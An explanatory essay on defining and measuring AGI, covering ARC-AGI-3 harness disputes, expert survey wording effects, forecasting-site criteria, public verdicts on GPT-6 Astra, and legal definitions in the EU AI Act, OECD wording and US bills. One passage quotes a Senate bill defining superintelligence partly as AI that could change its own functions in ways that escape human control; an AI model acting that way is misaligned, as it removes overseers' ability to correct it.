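In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that does more than preserve memory. Models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program's predictions against what happened, and used it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. That somewhat overstates its performance, because the team replayed games that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Even so, the same model weights have now scored 13%, 38% and 95%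 on the same 25 games. This fits Bennett's argument that success is a property of software together with whatever surrounds it.

Some systems keep much of what they learn outside the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-source language model that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about a game with a few moves at a time, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It does not train the model on the test games, so what it learns about a game is in those files and in the text the model is currently reading. Frieder credits the result to many design choices working together rather than to any single component.

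### Which condition is fair

ARC Prize uses a standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and to measure a model's intelligence without counting the cleverness of whoever wrote the harness. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions.

To show the danger, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, up from zero. On bp35, which only two of 14 people finished, it scored zero with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three the researchers had used, so the harness helped on one new game but not on another. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize suggests for its conclusion that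 gains from such harnesses on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI objects that the standard harness prevents its models from using their earlier private reasoning. It trains them to use that reasoning throughout a conversation, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing mathematical problem and finished a Pokémon game, so a score of 7.8% on small puzzle games seemed suspicious. The settings that raised the score contain no advice about the games, and any developer can use them.

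The comparison with people supports OpenAI here. ARC Prize stresses that people and models got identical information, but people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A model in the standard harness keeps its earlier reasoning only if it has written it down. ARC Prize could reply that the model is free to write down whatever it needs, and that deciding what to remember is part of learning. Astra became good at this and invented a compact shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state.

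According to the technology site Noqta, Chollet rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general-purpose settings available to all users. This is a reasonable way to stop developers from supplying the strategy themselves. To apply it, though, an examiner has to know why a developer wrote the harness, and can't tell that from the system's behaviour in the game.

*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, criticises a comparison that spread widely after Astra's release, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had published the misleading comparison too. The article adds that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. That distinction matters more to a developer who connects the model to other software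 than to someone who uses ChatGPT, which already includes the memory features.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems the best solution. In its testing policy, it describes the two harnesses as being for "different evaluation questions". The standard harness is neutral between companies but not between designs, because it favours models that put their thoughts into visible notes. The adapter favours companies that have built good memory software. To measure how a model learns over many moves, an examiner has to give it some kind of memory, and the choice of memory affects the result.

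Anyone comparing scores also has to check which games they come from. OpenAI's experiment used the public set, while ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private set. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but the current testing policy describes them as harder.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity in action efficiency, but it declined to call the model an AGI. OpenAI's president had in effect called it one.

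ARC Prize has described AGI in several ways, and they don't all set the same standard.

| Date | Description of AGI | What would show that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Chollet's criterion, that nobody can create tasks easy for ordinary people but hard for AI | A failed search for such tasks |
| March 2025 | No gap remains between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI | The same, though "people" need not mean ordinary people |
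| Spring 2026 | The ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | Success with every human skill, at human efficiency |
| April 2026 | A system that "can learn like a human" | Unclear, since "like" could refer to speed, range or method |
| September 2026 | The spring 2026 wording again | Success with every human skill, at human efficiency |

The word "any" in the definition explains most of ARC Prize's caution. One skill that a system cannot learn shows that it falls short of the definition, but success at 55 games can't show that it would learn every other skill. ARC Prize points out that its games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of life. In April it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and called its human data "the receipt". If passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, ARC Prize was consistent in treating failure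 as evidence against AGI in April and refusing to accept success as proof in September.

"As efficiently" also leaves room for disagreement, because the definition doesn't specify which kind of efficiency matters. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but its best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the model cost roughly 27 times as much. Most of the human fee pays for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses, priced as electricity, would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. A person may therefore be less efficient than Astra in moves but far more efficient in energy.

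ARC Prize declined to declare AGI when a model mastered its newest test, but the record mostly suggests that it wasn't moving the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* had already described the gap between people and AI as a moving target that would require new versions of the test, and ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It has kept its definition and replaced its test, which is legitimate when the definition covers every human skill and the test covers only some.

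The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may be harder to defend in this way. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 and that it will concern the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Chollet's 2024 criterion referred to tasks that ordinary people find easy. If the new tasks call for small inventions that most people manage, such as improvising a tool, they will fit that criterion. If they call for scientific discoveries, most people would fail them too, and counting a machine's failure as evidence against AGI would raise the standard.

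### Learning a game and inventing a method

Results on other tests are less impressive than on ARC-AGI-3, though most of the models tested are older than Astra. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* 10 or 30 times in a row. It gave them the rulebook, told them that only the last fifth of the games would count, and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly improved and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. ARC-AGI-3 games take people a few minutes, whereas mastering *Earthborne Rangers* can take dozens of sessions of several hours each. A system could therefore learn a small game's rules quickly and still fail to improve with long practice.

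Invention is harder to test because an examiner has to know that an idea is new to the system. The AI company Prime Intellect had models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 do AI research without internet access, partly because earlier agents might have relied too heavily on other people's work. None of them found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. Without internet access, a model can't look up an idea during the test, but it can still use what it learned in training.

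One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in Zeng and colleagues' harness. So working out the rules of a small game and inventing a research method seem to be different abilities, although a better harness might also have helped the models invent a method. The standards also differ, because Prime Intellect compared the models' methods with the published literature, while ARC Prize compared the models with members of the public.

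An examiner could test whether a model can invent a method, rather than recall one, by asking it to match a method that is not yet published or is too recent to be in its training data. But later models may have that method in their training data, so the examiner would have to keep finding new ones.

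## How much the choice of sentence changes the answer

A one-sentence definition of AGI leaves some choices open, and reasonable ways of making them often lead to different answers. AI researchers have given dates decades apart for two very similar descriptions of human-level AI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, specialists disagreed about whether it was an AGI.

### Every task or every occupation

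The best evidence on wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. In October 2023 the researchers wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and described the subject only vaguely so that people with strong views would not be more likely to reply. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent got a random selection of the questions, which included two descriptions of human-level AI:

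- "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On this, 1,714 people gave forecasts.
- "Full automation of labor" arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that in every one of them it would be possible to build machines that "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. On this, 774 people gave forecasts.

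For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. The second question even uses the word "task" for an occupation.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. For a 10% chance, the years were 2027 and 2037. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 50% dates are where the average curve reaches 50%, not the median of the respondents' answers.

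A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, so a gap of 69 years is strange. Other surveys also found large gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away, a gap of 77 years. In 2022 the gap was 104 years.

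Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason but offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the people forecasting full automation had to start by considering four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then naming an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have led them to forecast later dates. Some people may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or taken automation to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers.

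The 69 years therefore measure the combined effect of the definition and the questions around it. This matters for any one-sentence definition, because readers given no examples will think of their own.

The last of these misreadings is easy to make. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the estimate for full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", a requirement the survey had expressly ruled out. Elsewhere they describe high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than doing every task. That wording comes from an older survey that used the same label. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), HLMI instead meant machines that could "collectively" do more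 than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

The form of the question changed the answer even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents received years and gave a probability for each, while the other half received probabilities and gave a year for each. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away.

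AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. Pooled this way, the experts' answers give full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single year, but pooling hides the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations without explaining it.

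The dates are now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. The effect of the wording has held up better than the forecasts, since it appeared in all three surveys.

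### A newer survey with a longer definition

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines an AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

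This definition specifies the comparison group, the year of comparison, the share of tasks and the price, all of which the 2023 wordings either left vague or set at an extreme. The institute also made the panel the judge by asking panellists to forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Without that condition, someone who held exactly the median expert's views would reach a 50% probability later, at around 2057. The conditional probability would have to be 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%, and the conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

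A footnote in the same article instead describes the forecast as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This version raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the very best, replaces 90% with an unspecified majority, and omits the cost limit, so a reader who saw only the footnote would misunderstand what the experts had predicted.

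The cost limit could rule out a real system. In its best ARC-AGI-3 run, Astra cost about 27 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human testers. If playing those games were a job, Astra would be too expensive to qualify, however well it played.

### From a label to a page of conditions

A forecasting website needs a definition that lets someone eventually decide whose forecast was right. Barnett (2020) asked users of one such site, Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A companion question is about the first "weakly general" system. The labels differ by one word, but their conditions have little in common. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of Barnett's question on a betting site, gives the full conditions for "general".

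| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and match the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
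| Practical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Programming | None | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level problems at the first attempt |

In July 2026 the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for the weaker version and November 2030 for the stronger one.

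Most of the additions prevent an easy success that the bare label would allow. Hostile judges make it harder for a chatbot to pass by being charming. The minimum for every subject stops strong results in some from hiding failure in others, and the first-attempt rule stops a system from producing many programs and submitting the best. Both questions also require a single "unified" system. Barnett explains that the system should, for example, be able to report its progress while it assembles the model car, so that several specialised programs joined together don't qualify. This requirement would exclude MIRI's imaginary Kludge AI. Under the 2019 survey's definition, by contrast, machines could qualify "collectively".

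The weaker version requires developers to build the system with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Without this limit, a good score might show only that the model had seen many similar exams. But a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten, and only its developer could prove otherwise. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast for "general" AI moved nearly three years closer, from October 2033 to November 2030, while the forecast for "weakly general" AI moved about three weeks later. The limit on exams may partly explain the difference, because a model could pass all the tests and still not qualify.

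Even a page of conditions still requires judgement. The site's administrators have to decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and a separate Metaculus question on the Turing test alone takes several paragraphs to define a pass. The question on "general" AI can be settled in three ways: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the conditions, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts. Under the second rule, the developers' word could be enough, but they would have to vouch for the model car and the exam scores, not just announce AGI.

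Checkable conditions also change what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues argue that such conditions inevitably describe something narrower than most people's idea of AGI and therefore easier to reach, which probably makes the dates on forecasting sites earlier than those in surveys. The 2026 figures fit this, since Metaculus gave November 2030 and the expert panel gave 2050, though the two forecasts also came from different people.

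Neither definition is a stricter version of the other. A system that met all of Barnett's conditions might still be unable to do most office jobs, and one that outperformed nearly all office workers might be unable to control a robot arm.

### One model, many verdicts

Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra. Brockman then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was more direct in an interview quoted by the AGI Society: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

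Jensen Huang said without any such qualification that "AGI has arrived". His company, Nvidia, had an interest in the matter, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The announcement was his second of the kind that year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. A product can be popular because people find it useful, even if it can't handle anything new.

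Other people have been clearer about their standards.

| Who | What the verdict depends on | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | No definition given | Yes, as a personal view |
| Huang | No definition given | Yes |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of abilities, gained through language | Yes, since the first large language models |
| Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, in *Nature* | "Reasonable standards" for general intelligence | Yes, already true of models before Astra |
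| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown |
| Ben Goertzel | Creativity, among other things | Not yet |
| Joscha Bach | Learning and reasoning well from far less data | Not yet |
| Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage | Success at eight or more of ten set tasks | Strong evidence of generality, if a system manages eight |

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He considers predicting the next word a special training task because it requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak or understand words and leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess, but he argues that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

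Bach expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to have read far less, yet to learn and reason much better. Most people would fail that standard too, so he seems to be describing an ideal rather than a human-level machine.

Goertzel has used Astra in his own work. He finds that it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He has decades of research experience, so the first complaint compares Astra to a high standard. A system that could do everything Goertzel can, but faster, would easily pass a test based on the average adult.

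Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten substantially different tasks that he and Brundage had drawn up, with the pass mark set in advance. Anyone can work out whether a system passes without asking them what they meant, though this doesn't make the list the correct account of generality.

The AGI Society assessed Astra against a long list of tests from the research literature. It concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot account for, the Society had to use evidence from earlier GPT models. The existing results are uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone who equates generality with breadth can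 accept both scores and call the model general, while someone who requires reliable performance can cite the AutomationBench score as evidence that it is not.

### One author's scoring of the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement and rates an example of each as high, partial or low on five criteria. It then applies each family to the claim that current AI systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

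| Family | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | It can, with a favourable choice of tasks |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
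| Levels of capability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, the systems are only "Emerging" |
| Human mental tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

"Clear about autonomy" means a definition specifies whether the system must set its own goals. A definition can get a high rating by specifying that the system doesn't have to. Aguilera Briones also considers a sixth position, which rejects any single definition and therefore gives no verdict.

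The claim's comparison with a "well-educated adult" comes from the fourth family, but the claim uses it the way the first family would. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match such an adult in all ten of their domains, whereas the claim requires only that it outperform one on many separate tasks. The two tests lead to opposite verdicts even though the phrase sounds equally demanding in both.

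These ratings are one person's opinion. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and says that other people still need to repeat the exercise. Regrouping the definitions did not change the main result, but Aguilera Briones devised the new grouping too. The first family's example reconstructs popular claims rather than a definition that a particular researcher defends, which makes low ratings more likely.

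Some of the ratings are open to question. For example, the human-test family is rated "high" for testability, which is judged by whether competent people would agree on the outcome, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different examiners may reach different scores.

The evidence behind the verdicts dates from 2024 and 2025. The "no" verdict under the efficient-learning definition rests partly on the best 2025 competition score on ARC-AGI-2, which was 24%. Later systems have done far better, and Astra has mastered a newer test, so the original reason for the "no" has largely gone. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI.

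Aguilera Briones rates definitions by how well they would support public verdicts, and acknowledges that other purposes would change the weights. A forecaster might prefer a definition linked to a measurable trend. Someone who wants early warning of danger might accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a public standard.

### Disagreements that evidence can settle

Agüera y Arcas and Bach would disagree even if they accepted all the same test results, so their dispute is about the definition, not the facts. Both know that language models learned from enormous amounts of text and can do many things. They differ over whether the amount of learning material should count against a system, and no further test of Astra could settle that.

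Goertzel's objection is partly factual. Researchers can investigate whether Astra can produce original ideas, once they agree on what counts as original. Whether an AGI must be creative at all depends on how we choose to define AGI. Agüera y Arcas's theory of language also includes the factual claim that a machine that masters language gains a much broader capacity. If models kept improving at language without improving at anything else, that would be evidence against him.

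Some AGI forecasts seem to conflict only because they date different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people use it widely and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The confusion can affect decisions. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

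Better definitions would not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines even when they use the same definition. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. They all knew what a Millennium Prize problem was but disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof survives independent scrutiny, AI will have solved one of these problems 14 years before the deadline.

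Astra's release could not settle the question of AGI in the same way. The people judging it had not agreed beforehand on the tasks, the human standard or the relevance of training, so each side could fit the new results into its existing view.

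## Short definitions in laws and contracts

A definition of AGI in a law or contract has to let people work out in advance, from information they actually have, whether it covers them. Its wording also has to last for years in a field that changes every few months. People can debate whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI while using different definitions, but a developer facing a fine of a million dollars a day has to follow the law's definition, and two companies whose agreement changes on the day AGI arrives have to share one. Scientific definitions don't have to meet these requirements, and Legg and Hutter's measure is useful to scientists although nobody can calculate it.

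### Six requirements for a legal definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019, later revised) draws six requirements for legal definitions from EU law, US law and good legislative practice, then checks existing definitions of AI against them.

| A legal definition should be | Meaning | Do definitions of AI succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It covers nothing that the law has no reason to regulate | No |
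| Not under-inclusive | It omits nothing that the law ought to regulate | No |
| Precise | Anyone can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | No |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Debatable |
| Practicable | Applying it takes little effort and only information that people normally have | Debatable, since no court could run a Turing test in every case |
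| Flexible | It survives technical progress | Yes |

Suppose a law is meant to prevent accidents with driverless cars and defines AI as software that can achieve goals in the world. The definition is over-inclusive because it covers chess programs, which cannot cause road accidents. It is also under-inclusive because a car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so its maker could argue that the law does not apply, and this argument gets stronger the worse the car drives.

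Carnap's requirement of exactness appears in this list as precision, and his requirement of similarity to the old concept as understandability. But Carnap wanted concepts that help scientists state general laws of nature, whereas Schuett wants a definition to pick out the cases that a particular statute should cover. A definition that suits one statute may therefore fail in another.

A vague legal definition can also be invalid. EU law requires that people be able to find out "unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

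Courts cope with vague words in many laws, but Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "artificial intelligence" is close to the extreme. If lawmakers leave the term undefined, judges have to define it later, case by case. Some legal scholars think judges would define it better, a view Schuett attributes largely to legal tradition.

He would rather have lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and describe the technique, use, capability or combination of these that causes it. For example, a law could apply to police use of facial recognition based on supervised learning. Each element is easier to check than "intelligence", and together they exclude many harmless systems.

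This works less well for AGI. A general system has no particular use, and nobody knows for certain which technique will produce one. The remaining option is to define AGI by its capabilities, but Schuett doubts that any definition of general intelligence can meet the six requirements, mainly because he expects it to be too vague. He suggests regulating narrower capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That definition is over-inclusive too, because it covers a simple program that gets better at backgammon by playing against itself.

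### How "significant generality" became a number

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, which Open Future (2025) quotes in full, defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of different tasks well. The definition includes self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as an example, so a model built another way could also qualify.

This definition sets a lower standard than AGI. It involves no comparison with people, and many models already meet it. But it doesn't specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range. Companies need to know this because providers of general-purpose models have legal duties, such as publishing a summary of their training content.

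The European Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, use the amount of computation in a model's training as a criterion for whether it is general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission chose computation partly because it is "straightforward for providers to estimate".

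A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts by using a common rule of thumb. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer doubles the training text, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²³ and the model is presumably general-purpose.

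An earlier draft would have covered both versions. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, reports that a working paper from the same year proposed 10²² operations as a proxy for generality and capability. The Commission raised the threshold to 10²³ within months, while the sentence in the Act stayed the same.

Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory preamble, uses a different measure, associating significant generality with models that have at least a billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, a model of exactly that size would need to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ operations. If it trained on less text, it could appear general by its parameter count but not by its training computation.

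The Commission lets the one-sentence definition override the numerical threshold in both directions. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a model that exceeds the threshold and generates text but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it has significant generality and handles a wide range of tasks well.

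Lawyers therefore still have to interpret the sentence. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that "significant generality" remains undefined and that companies must still examine closely what their models can do. It suggests that the vagueness is deliberate, to leave room for rapid technical change.

The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the text of the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). Systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced models that could have a significant impact on the EU market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as carrying systemic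 risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the Commission's indicative test as whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

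### What lawmakers gain and lose by counting operations

The sentence in the AI Act doesn't depend on implementation, but regulators made it usable by measuring part of the implementation, the number of operations used in training. Companies can apply this test before a model exists, because they have to plan the computation in order to buy or rent the chips. An exam would require a trained model. Counting operations also avoids comparisons with humans and exam questions that could leak into the training data. In Schuett's terms, the number is precise and practicable.

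But the amount of computation is only loosely related to generality. Chollet would rate a model as less intelligent if it needed more experience to reach the same skill. If that extra experience also required more computation, the model would be more likely to count as general-purpose under the guidelines.

The number also doesn't reflect what happens after training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games varied greatly with its harness, even though its training computation was the same. A regulator who looked only at the number of training operations could not tell the weakest of these systems from the strongest.

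A fixed computation threshold will also go out of date as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, so a law that relied on it alone would gradually miss more of the systems it was meant to cover. The threshold therefore works best as a filter. Most companies can use it to check easily whether the law applies to them, and people can judge the few difficult cases by the written definition. The EU does roughly this, though companies near the threshold face some uncertainty.

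### The OECD's sentence and its additions

Lawmakers who want to cover AI in general often borrow a sentence that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. It describes a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The United States put this sentence into federal law (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)). Mississippi's *House Bill 1723* (2026), a bill to define "artificial intelligence", went to the governor with the same wording.

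Taken literally, the sentence covers a thermostat. A person sets the objective of 19 degrees, and the thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, which influences a real environment. The Mississippi bill adds that AI systems perceive their environments, "abstract such perceptions into models" and use those models to work out options. A simple thermostat does none of this, so the addition excludes it, but it does so by describing what happens inside the system, which the first sentence avoided.

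The OECD also had to revise its one-sentence definition in November 2023. It dropped the condition that people define the objectives, and it added "content" to the list of outputs because "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" was an awkward description of what a chatbot or an image generator produces. Although government experts had drafted the definition for other governments to use, it still needed a longer document to explain its terms, which the OECD published as an explanatory memorandum in March 2024.

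A state that copies such a sentence also depends on whoever maintains the original. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a government's ability to contest an imported definition, certify for itself what meets it, and revise it with public accountability. Mississippi can amend its own statute, but if it keeps the 2019 wording, the OECD's later guidance will apply to a sentence that differs from the one in the statute.

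### American rules on frontier models and superintelligence

California's SB 53, which the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists among the laws already signed, avoids defining AGI and instead applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many different tasks. The law doesn't specify how general the output must be, but this rarely matters, since hardly anyone would use that much computation to train a model with a single use. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a condition unrelated to the model's abilities.

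A definition of this kind is deliberately under-inclusive. A similar 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, which may require more legislation. The bill sets a clear rule for a few companies now instead of a vague one for everybody.

The US Congress has put "artificial general intelligence" into a statute without defining it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 2026. The committee's tasks include planning for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it. The section uses the term four times, but its list of definitions covers only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".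 The omission does little harm, because the section imposes no duties on companies. The committee can choose a working definition and explain it in the report it must send Congress by the end of January 2027.

Two bills come closer to a legal definition of AGI, although both use the word "superintelligence". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September of that year. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily acquire through modification, three characteristics:

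- it can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments and pursue broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks", including learning;
- it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

Many researchers use "AGI" to mean a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, so the bill's superintelligence is roughly an AGI that can also act alone and modify itself. The definition leaves the usual choices open, including which humans to compare the system with and which tasks count. But no company's duties depend on the definition. The bill would require developers to join a federal testing programme if their systems took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. The definition describes what the programme should watch for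 and advise Congress about.

The senators also provided for the number to age. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but it may be slow. The four thresholds have different legal effects:

| Operations in training | Where | Effect of exceeding the number |
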